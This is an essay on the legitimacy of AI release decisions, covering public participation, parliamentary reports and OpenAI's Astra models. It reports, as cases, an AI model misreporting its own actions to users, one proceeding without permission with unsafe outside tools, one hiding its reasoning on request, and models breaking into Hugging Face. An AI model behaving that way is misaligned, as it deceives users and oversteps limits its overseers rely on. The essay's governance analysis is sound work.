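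The panel can't shorten the list by inviting only the people its decision will affect, because it doesn't know who they are until it has decided. If it approves the model, Dana may die. If it refuses, Dana is safe but somebody else may miss a treatment the model would have helped discover. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle has to cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, and that this means giving nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything.

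Courts have dealt with a smaller version of this problem. In a 1990 Texas asbestos case that Solum discusses, 2,298 people claimed compensation. The court sorted them into five groups by type of injury, put 160 randomly selected cases before juries, and applied the results to the others. An appeals court later held that this violated the defendant's right to a jury trial.

Under Solum's rule, people should have their own hearing where that is practicable, even if the hearing costs more than the added accuracy is worth. Where it isn't practicable, they should have an adequate representative, and the court must give their interests full and fair consideration. He also describes intermediate rights for members of a large group, who might be able to dispute the choice of representative, send in written arguments, speak on a single issue, or leave the group and sue separately.

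Dana can't leave the group, because she would still live among people who have the model. But a regulator could offer her some of the other rights. Patients' organisations could challenge whoever claimed to speak for patients, and hospitals and water companies could give evidence on how long they need to repair their software.

Another possibility is an assembly chosen by lot. If a regulator drew 500 people from the whole world, they would include about 21 Americans and 4 Britons on average, and each person's chance of a seat would be 1 in 16 million. A fair lottery would treat everyone equally, but almost everyone would be left without a seat and could not vote the members out if they disliked the result.

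The comparison with legislation is more promising. Nobody has a right to a personal hearing before a legislature passes a law, even one that will affect them greatly. Solum thinks people take enough part in legislation if they have an equal vote for representatives and are free to criticise them. A general limit on risk is much like a law, so an elected legislature could set it without hearing from everybody. But the decision to release a particular model depends on the facts of the case, as a lawsuit does, so people with an unusual amount at stake have a stronger claim to be heard individually.

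### The company, the experts and Parliament

The company knows its model better than anyone else and can act within hours when something goes wrong. It also owns the model, which gives it a better claim to decide than an outsider has. The strongest objection to letting the company decide is that its executives gain from a release, while most of the people at risk can't dismiss them.

In October 2026 former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that they had left over safety concerns. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, concluded that companies must not be free to "unleash dangers they cannot control", according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

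Independent experts needn't have a financial interest in the release, and they can estimate its risks better than most politicians or voters. But, as Estlund's question about bosses implies, knowing how large a risk is doesn't give them the right to decide how much of it other people should bear.

On 18 November the same committee, whose members come from three parties, recommended a division of labour. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), holds that decisions about the risks society should accept, and about the safeguards against them, must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament. Researchers should inform those decisions. The committee found ten gaps in the UK's rules, which lack or have too little of the following:

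- definitions of acceptable harm and thresholds for risk
- legal powers to obtain access to models
- independent verification of companies' safety claims
- controls on training, containment and use inside the company
- evidence of safety before release
- compulsory reporting of incidents
- powers to restrict or halt deployment
- safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
- liability and redress for harm
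- protection for whistleblowers

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests frontier models and has considerable expertise. The committee praises its work but points out that it is not a regulator. Companies don't have to give it access to new models before release or tell it about incidents. If the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, nobody has to act on the institute's view.

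The committee's position clearly answers Lazar's question about who should decide. Voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk, and ministers have to defend their choices in Parliament. It also limits experts to what they are good at. The position works better for setting the general level of acceptable risk than for deciding on individual releases, since voters can hardly judge a government on each of dozens of models. A government can also have the power to halt a release without having a duty to approve every one.

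Governments also have their own interests. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), observes that the British government has focused on the economic growth AI may bring, although it has taken important steps to reduce some risks, especially to national security. Many British regulators deal with some harms from AI, but no single body coordinates them, so some people who suffer harm will get no redress.

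The Joint Committee on Human Rights also warns that minorities, including Black people and other ethnic minorities, are especially exposed to harm from AI. The most serious problem with leaving the decision to elected politicians is that a majority can vote for a risk that falls mainly on a minority. Elections therefore need to be combined with limits on who may bear a risk, such as the exclusions that Porter and colleagues proposed for robotaxis.

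### Should the public decide directly?

If elected politicians may neglect some of the people at risk, one remedy is to ask the public itself. Many writers have called for "democratising" AI in this sense, with more people taking part in more decisions about how companies build and use it. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes this in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), where he makes five objections:

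- AI doesn't create a special need for public authorisation.
- Wider participation would duplicate institutions that democracies already have.
- It takes a lot of time and money, which leads to injustice.
- Participants would overlook important moral problems.
- More participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted the call for it.

Stone and Mittelstadt dispute the claim about authorisation. By their account, Himmelreich reasons that organisations use AI in systems that are already coercive, or that AI doesn't make coercion more pervasive. They reply that a new relation of power needs justifying whether or not it is coercive. Their reply is persuasive about frontier models, because the company that releases one gains a power over Dana without coercing her.

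The charge of duplication also looks weak here, at least in Britain, because the Commons committee found so many institutions missing. The objection about cost is much stronger. Suppose a consultation on a release takes six evenings. A retired engineer can attend, but a nurse with two jobs and a child probably can't, so the consultation may give more influence to people who already have plenty. Paying people to attend and choosing them by lot would reduce this problem but make the process even more expensive.

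Himmelreich would rather improve the democratic quality of the government departments and agencies that already make such decisions than have more citizens take part in each decision, so he isn't defending rule by companies. His position is close to the Commons committee's view, and it means that his objections apply much more to public votes on single releases than to a parliamentary vote on a limit.

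Some experiments have tested how well the public can do a related task, writing rules for a model's behaviour. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the statements with the broadest support into a public "constitution", trained a model on it, and compared that model with one trained on the constitution Anthropic's staff had written.

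*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang and colleagues, compares a model trained on a publicly written constitution with one trained on Anthropic's own. About half of the public constitution's content overlapped with Anthropic's. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless, but the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions measured. In a similar exercise in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge possible answers from a model. Their views mostly agreed with OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, and OpenAI changed some of the rules where they didn't.

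These results are good evidence that ordinary people can contribute usefully to technical decisions. They also meet part of Solum's test, because what people said affected the models or the rules. But the companies chose the questions, selected the participants and decided what to do with the answers, and nobody asked the participants whether to release a model. Rules for how a chatbot should behave are also easier to discuss than a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, which participants would need considerable help to assess.

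### People in other countries

Dana may live in a country whose government has no influence over the company. The Commons committee notes that most leading developers are based in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could ban a model's sale in Britain, but attackers abroad could still use it against a British hospital. If the British public has little say in an American release, people in poorer countries with less market power have even less.

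In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal criticise the common assumption that AI governance is good if it leads to good outcomes and avoids bad ones, because this ignores how people make the decisions. They treat AI governance as global and hold that political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum. By that standard, much of the existing global governance of AI falls short. In related work, they point out that much of it consists of non-binding ethical guidelines.

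The strongest objection is practical, because there is no world electorate and the obvious substitutes are poor. If every country had one vote, the 10,000 or so people of Tuvalu would count for as much as the 1.4 billion of India. If votes were proportional to population, governments that don't allow free elections would cast a large share of them. An American company could fairly ask why the consent of such a government should make releasing a model more legitimate.

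Less ambitious arrangements already exist for other risks. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a project, such as a nuclear power station, that is likely to cause significant environmental harm across a border has to notify the countries at risk. It must also give the public in those countries an opportunity to comment equivalent to the one it gives its own public. It still makes the final decision, but it has to take the comments into account.

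A similar treaty for AI could require the company's home government to hear from foreign hospitals and regulators before an irreversible release. Dana would have no vote, but somebody could present her side in time to affect the decision. The Commons committee wants to go further and is collecting evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027.

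### What people regard as legitimate

Companies and governments also have a practical reason to let people take part, since people may then accept the decision more readily. In studies of courts and the police, the psychologist Tom Tyler found that people's willingness to defer to authorities depends heavily on whether they think the process was fair, even when the decision goes against them. His findings are about whether people see a decision as legitimate, which is a separate question from whether the decision-makers had the right to make it.

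Other evidence suggests that companies can't rely on just any procedure to have this effect. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports nine surveys of American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each survey had between 384 and 538 respondents, who read 20 to 30 short scenarios in which a company's computer program made a decision, such as choosing songs or advertisements, taking down a video, picking job applicants or settling insurance claims. Respondents rated their agreement with "This decision is legitimate" from −100 to +100.

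The researchers varied what the company did to govern the program. The baseline was a notice that a program had made the decision. When respondents didn't know the outcome of the decision, the other measures changed the average rating as follows.

| What the company did | Change compared with a notice |
|---|---|
| Offered an appeal to a review board | +4.5 |
| Commissioned a yearly independent audit | −3.0 |
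| Hired a professional to oversee the program | −6.5 |
| Carried out an impact assessment | −6.6 |

These differences are small on a 200-point scale, and only the appeal raised ratings. Martin and Waldman had expected all the measures to raise ratings, and the more robust ones to raise them more. They concluded that notices and impact statements, which are common in practice and in proposed laws, don't generally make decisions seem more legitimate.

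The outcome mattered more. Decisions that turned out badly for the person concerned had an average rating of −4, compared with 33 for those that turned out well. Offering an appeal raised the rating for bad outcomes to 18 and made little difference for good ones. When a decision was based partly on race, an appeal raised the rating for bad outcomes only from −44 to −33, so respondents seem to have thought that some reasons for a decision are unacceptable whatever the procedure.

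These surveys are about decisions that programs make about individuals, not people's decisions about whether to release a program. The difference matters most for appeals, the one measure that clearly worked. Appeals may be the hardest measure to provide for a release, because a review board can pay an insurance claim that a program wrongly refused but can't undo a catastrophe. The reports that AI companies publish now are closer to notices and impact assessments, which didn't work.

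Gallup surveyed about 3,000 American adults in 2025 on who should write the rules for companies that develop AI, and let them choose more than one answer. Slightly more than half chose the government, about as many wanted the companies to agree on shared rules, and only about one in six would let each company write its own. About seven in ten wanted independent experts to carry out safety tests. Few Americans therefore seem to favour the present arrangement, in which each developer writes and applies its own framework, although Gallup did not ask who should make the final decision on a release.

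Even overwhelming public support wouldn't prove that a company had the right to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct became public. They think such misplaced trust is especially likely with automated systems, because companies keep the details secret and people tend to stop questioning things they use every day. Someone who relies on a model for her job may find its maker's decisions acceptable mainly because she can't imagine working without it.

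Public disapproval can be mistaken too, since people may reject a careful decision because a risk worth taking turned out badly. Perceived legitimacy is still worth measuring because a company needs customers, staff and political goodwill. People who think it has no right to decide alone can therefore put pressure on it to share the decision, as campaigners against sweatshops did with Nike and Apple.

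## How can a release procedure be judged fair or unfair?

People who want a company to share its decisions, or to make them more carefully, need to identify particular faults in how it decides now. The arguments about bets, trials, health care and hearings suggest seven questions that a journalist, a regulator or Dana's family could ask about a release without repeating the company's tests.

| Question | What would show a failure |
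|---|---|
| Did the company fix the rules before it knew the result? | It set or changed a pass mark after testing the model |
| Did it follow the rules? | It skipped a step, or can't show when each step took place |
| Did it publish its reasons? | The reasons are missing or late, or would fit the opposite decision equally well |
| Were the reviewers independent of those who profit? | Their pay, shares or jobs depend on the release |
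| Could the reviewers refuse? | They had no power to stop a release, or there is no sign that they ever would |
| Can people appeal, and can the company undo the decision? | Nobody has to answer an objection, or the company can't withdraw the model |
| Do people who suffer harm get compensation? | They can't find out who is responsible, or the company can't pay |

OpenAI's Astra models are a good test case for these questions because within eleven weeks the company released one version, cancelled the next and released a third.

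### What OpenAI decided about Astra

According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. The company expanded its tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

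In a single announcement on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, at first limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, the internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and "OpenAI leadership" determined that the safeguards were sufficient.

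OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

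GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI also rated it High for AI self-improvement, a level GPT-6 Astra had not reached. Presumably the company's leadership, which has the final say on releases, decided to shelve GPT-6.1 and release GPT-6.2.

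### Rules, records and reasons

Gamblers have to agree which faces of a die win before anyone throws it, because even a balanced die doesn't protect the other players if one of them can name the winning faces afterwards. A company that chooses its pass mark after seeing a model's score has the same advantage as that player. It may do this without being dishonest, since people who have worked on a model for a year can easily persuade themselves that a disappointing test was a bad test.

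OpenAI set its Critical threshold for cyberattacks in April 2025, about sixteen months before applying it to Astra. It applied the threshold against its own commercial interest, even though the evidence was mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI deserves credit for not using that last finding as an excuse to rate the model High.

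The rules for what should happen after a Critical rating were much less settled. The framework didn't specify safeguards for that level, and OpenAI had promised to fill in the details before any of its models reached it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two advocacy groups, points out that OpenAI gave Astra the rating without having done so. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the first warning, said the company would revise the framework and described security requirements it had drawn up in the preceding weeks. OpenAI was therefore judging Astra's safeguards by standards it had written while preparing Astra for release.

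Probably nobody in April 2025 knew enough to write good safeguards for a model like Astra, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI waited until it had a model to judge before revising its framework. It could have done that in the spring of 2026, when it knew nearly as much and had less at stake.

OpenAI also changed the tests it used to judge whether a model was approaching the Critical level in biology. In Astra's system card, it retired two of the three tests and introduced three new ones. Changing tests in the middle of a decision is normally a warning sign, but OpenAI reported Astra's results on the retired tests, so outsiders can check that the change didn't help Astra pass. Astra scored about 11 per cent on one, where the threshold was 90 per cent, and zero on the other, where it was 30 per cent.

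The new tests are harder to check because OpenAI published their thresholds together with Astra's scores, so nobody outside the company can tell which came first. OpenAI called the thresholds preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. If it had filed them with a regulator before running the tests, outsiders could confirm that the thresholds came first.

A cautious decision can fail the same test. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell just short of the bar for safety. Jain justified the decision by comparing the model with its predecessor, which suggests that the bar was roughly "no worse than last time". That is a sensible minimum, but it does not limit harm well. Suppose that a model misreports what it has done in 1 task out of 1,000, and its successor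 does the same. If people trust the successor with ten times as many important tasks, it will deceive them about ten times as many, even though its rate of misreporting has not changed. A hospital that had been waiting for GPT-6.1 to help repair its software could also fairly ask which rule had kept it waiting.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its rules. In its framework, OpenAI had committed to halting development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and then went on with smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August, four days before it confirmed the Critical rating. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2026) said Astra's release was delayed partly by the pause and partly by extra safety work.

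Whether OpenAI complied depends on when its duty to halt began. If it began with the confirmed rating on 1 September, OpenAI had already described its new controls by then and had nothing to halt. If it began on 7 August, when the company could not rule the rating out, its work over the following days looks more doubtful. The wording allows both readings, and only OpenAI has had to choose between them. A court would settle such a question by examining dated records and hearing opposing arguments.

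OpenAI's published reasons for releasing GPT-6 Astra are unusually full and include evidence against release. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at hiding its reasoning when researchers told it to. The company also corrected its account after publication, adding on 9 September that seeing no failures in testing doesn't establish that the model is reliable everywhere, and revising some health results on 22 September because it had set up a test wrongly. Daniels and Sabin wanted health services to publish the reasons for their decisions so that people could find such mistakes.

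But readers could find these mistakes only after the release. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on the day it launched the model, and did the same with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The fuller Safeguards Report behind the September decision is confidential because parts of it might help attackers. That is a good reason not to publish it, but confidentiality makes it more important for someone independent to read it.

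Outsiders most need to know how the evidence led to the decision. OpenAI described Astra's abilities and safeguards at length and concluded that the safeguards were sufficient, but it did not publish how much risk it thought remained or how much would have been too much. One way to assess published reasons is to ask whether they could equally justify the opposite decision. "We have strengthened our safeguards" could introduce either a release or a further delay, whereas "The model was less honest than its predecessor" could hardly introduce a release. By that measure, OpenAI explained the cancellation better than the launch, even though it explained the cancellation mainly through the press.

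### Reviewers who can refuse

A hypothetical reviewer who owns £2 million of a company's shares, and expects a delay to cut their price by 5 per cent, would lose £100,000 by voting for the delay. She may still vote for it, but people at risk from the model have no reason to rely on that. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's leaders, so it can offer expertise but not independent review.

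Outside testers influenced GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one example. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, received access on 26 October and found that an early version, running without its separate biological filters, rarely refused requests to help evade biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

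However, SecureBio's job was to examine one kind of danger, and a tester with that job can't decide whether the model should be released. Testers can also run short of time. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that it had limited time to test GPT-6 Astra and could not complete some of its planned evaluations. OpenAI released the model anyway, as it was entitled to do.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest claim to be able to refuse a release. Its present powers come from a restructuring in October 2025, when OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public mission as well as shareholders) controlled by a non-profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change in return for about twenty concessions. One requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial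 interests, when deciding safety and security questions. Another allows the committee, which is part of the non-profit's board, to require the company to reduce risks and to halt a release.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified about these powers in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the trial transcript, which Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions its requests for more information before its final review had also caused delays, and that nobody at the company had resisted.

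A single refusal shows that reviewers can turn down a model, whereas a written power that nobody has used leaves this in doubt. Suppose that reviewers who are free to refuse would turn down one model in ten, on average. They would have a 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, chance of approving 20 models in a row, while reviewers who can't refuse would be certain to approve all 20. An outsider who began by thinking the two kinds of reviewer equally likely should, after 20 approvals, be 1/(1 + 0.12), or about 89 per cent, sure that these reviewers can't refuse.

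Kolter's testimony shows that the committee can delay a model, but not that it would insist on holding back one the company badly wanted to release. The company's easy agreement may mean that the two delays were only minor inconveniences. Neither can have been Astra's delay in August, since he testified three months earlier. In explaining how it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, OpenAI named the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership, not the committee. If the committee's members reviewed Astra and chose not to object, they can be held accountable for that decision, but if they never reviewed it, their silence is not a judgment on the release.

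Not For Private Gain also questions whether the committee is independent enough. In September, Kolter was the only member of the non-profit's board who did not also sit on the company's board, although OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second. Two directors who joined in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The committee's members work part-time, and there was no public evidence that they had their own staff. The campaigners are not neutral, because they opposed the restructuring. OpenAI could still answer most of their points by publishing the contract that defines the committee's powers and a list of the committee's staff.

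On paper, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is better separated from the people who profit than OpenAI's committee is, though it can do less about a particular model. Its members hold no shares in the company, and Anthropic designed the Trust to choose a majority of the company's board. But Anthropic usually only has to inform the Trust of its decision about a model, not get its approval. A trustee who thought next week's release too dangerous could help to replace the directors, but probably not in time to stop it.

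### Undoing a release

Reviewers make mistakes, so it matters what people can do after a decision. OpenAI gave some of Astra's users a way to challenge the system's decisions about them. If monitoring pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to look at what the model was doing and let it continue. Security researchers can apply for wider access if the ordinary safeguards block their work. Both appeals are useful, but they serve people who want more from the model. A hospital that thinks access is already too wide can write to OpenAI, complain to a regulator or go to court, but OpenAI doesn't have to answer before it goes ahead.

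Under a fair appeals process, organisations with a lot at stake could raise objections before a model is released. Someone who took no part in the decision would have to answer them with reasons. Rivals might use appeals to slow one another down. A short deadline would limit this, as would requiring each objection to include evidence the company had not considered.

Companies more often promise to monitor a model and correct their mistakes. This is reasonable if the model runs on the company's own servers, although attackers will still know about any flaw the model has already revealed to them. Withdrawing a model also becomes more expensive as customers build their businesses around it, so a company should decide before the release what evidence would make it withdraw. OpenAI already records the conditions that would undermine its judgment of a risk. If it published them, outsiders could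 tell it when one had been met.

None of this works with published weights. In 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open model in years to run more safety tests, and AI News quotes Altman's explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". People who have downloaded the weights can keep using them, remove the safeguards and pass on copies, whatever the company learns later.

Suppose that a model has a flaw that causes one unit of harm per day for as long as attackers can use it, and that the company discovers the flaw after 30 days. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can stop the harm at 30 units. If the company has published the weights, the harm continues until defences catch up. If that takes two years from release, the total is 730 units, about 24 times as much. To keep the expected harm the same, the company would have to make such mistakes about one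 twenty-fourth as often when it publishes weights. A procedure that relies on later revision is therefore much too weak for publishing weights, even if it is good enough for a model on a server.

This argument leaves room for some open models. Outside researchers can study published weights, and no company can cut off the people who depend on them. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, also observes that most open models are well behind the frontier. Many of their mistakes would therefore do less damage. A company with a more capable model could first run it on its own servers for six months, while it could still revise its decision, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happened.

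The remaining remedy is compensation, which may be the only one available to Dana's family. To collect it, they would need to know which model the attackers had used. That can be difficult even for the developer to find out. OpenAI took a week to discover that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Lehane wants the law to require developers to give prompt written notice to organisations whose systems their models break into during development or testing. This would help Hugging Face more than Dana, because it wouldn't cover attacks by customers after a release.

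The company would also have to be able to pay. Take a model with a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills 1,000 people, and suppose that a court would award £2 million for each death. The expected cost is only

1/20,000 × 1,000 × £2,000,000 = £100,000 a year,

which any frontier developer could afford. But if the disaster happened, the bill would be £2 billion, or 20,000 years' worth of such payments. A company can't save up for this, so it would need insurance, a fund shared by the whole industry, or a guarantee from the state. Many countries solved a similar problem for nuclear power. Operators there are liable without any proof that they were at fault, and have to carry insurance, although the law usually caps what they must pay. A company that released a model with no such arrangement would leave the people at risk to act as its insurers, without a premium.

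### What rivals do to the rules

Rules fixed in advance are most useful when they are expensive to keep, and competition is one of the main reasons they are. Suppose two companies have each promised to delay any dangerous model until its safeguards are finished. This table gives one company's yearly profit in billions of pounds, using invented figures. The other company faces the same choice.

| | The rival keeps its promise | The rival breaks its promise |
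|---|---|---|
| The company keeps its promise | 10 | 4 |
| The company breaks its promise | 14 | 7 |

The company earns 4 billion more by breaking its promise if the rival keeps to the rules, and 3 billion more if the rival doesn't. If both companies reason this way, both break their promises and earn 7 billion each, when they could have earned 10 billion each by keeping them. They can break a promise without openly ignoring a rule, for example by raising a threshold or deciding that a test was too strict. Anthropic's explanation for no longer promising to pause regardless of its competitors is essentially an argument about the payoffs in this table.

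OpenAI's pause in August suggests that the table is somewhat too bleak. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause only days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public, so a delay could have been costly, but OpenAI slowed down anyway and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a month later. After an embarrassing breach, a company may gain more from looking careful than from being first.

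Still, those delays were short. GPT-6 Astra came out less than four weeks after the first warning, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks after OpenAI cancelled its predecessor. Nobody yet knows whether a leading company would keep a rule that delayed a release by a year.

In the example, a penalty of more than £4 billion would make each company keep its promise whatever the other did. California's maximum of a million dollars per violation is far below that. The European Union can fine a company 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, but this would reach £4 billion only for a company with a turnover above £133 billion. The power to take a model off the European market is a much stronger threat, because it removes the reward for releasing early.

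### Proposals for outside review

OpenAI itself accepts that the present arrangement is unsatisfactory. Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in September that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and called for mandatory national requirements. He wants the states to act until Congress does. He endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature and were headed to the governor, including some that OpenAI had not supported before. He attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

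One of these bills, SB 813, would create a process for designating independent organisations as qualified to assess AI risks. This would make review more independent, because the company would no longer be the only judge of who counts as a proper reviewer. But the designation alone would not give a reviewer the power to stop a release.

It also matters who picks the assessor. Suppose that each of five qualified organisations has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. If a regulator assigns one of them, the model has a 20 per cent chance of being approved. If the company can try each in turn until one approves, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Another of the four bills, AB 1405, would make AI auditors register and meet standards of independence and transparency. This should discourage the worst auditors, but the simplest remedy is to stop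 companies from choosing their own assessors.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for the industry. Such a body could draw on the people who understand the models best, and could act faster than a legislature. If all the leading developers had to follow its rules, none would fall behind the others by being careful. But its members would all profit from lenient rules, and might also favor rules that newcomers would struggle to meet. Hospitals, insurers and independent scientists would need enough seats to block a decision, because advisory seats wouldn't give them that power. Lehane is right that industry standards should add to public regulation and not replace it.

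OpenAI's proposal for shared limits, from the end of November, most directly addresses the need to fix rules in advance. Developers would agree on the limits before any of them had a model to defend, and the limits would apply equally to rivals. The proposal can't constrain anyone until OpenAI or somebody else fills in the details. It would also need an outside party to decide when a company had reached a limit, because companies that decided this for themselves would soon be interpreting their own rules again.

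All these proposals leave open what happens if the reviewers haven't finished by the planned release date. At present the release can go ahead, so a company loses nothing by giving testers access late, and problems the testers didn't have time to find go unreported. With new medicines, the manufacturer has to wait until regulators approve the drug. A similar rule for the most dangerous models would give companies a strong reason to hand them over early and answer questions quickly. It would also let slow or timid reviewers hold back useful models for no good reason, so reviewers should have a deadline and should have to publish their grounds if they ask for more time.
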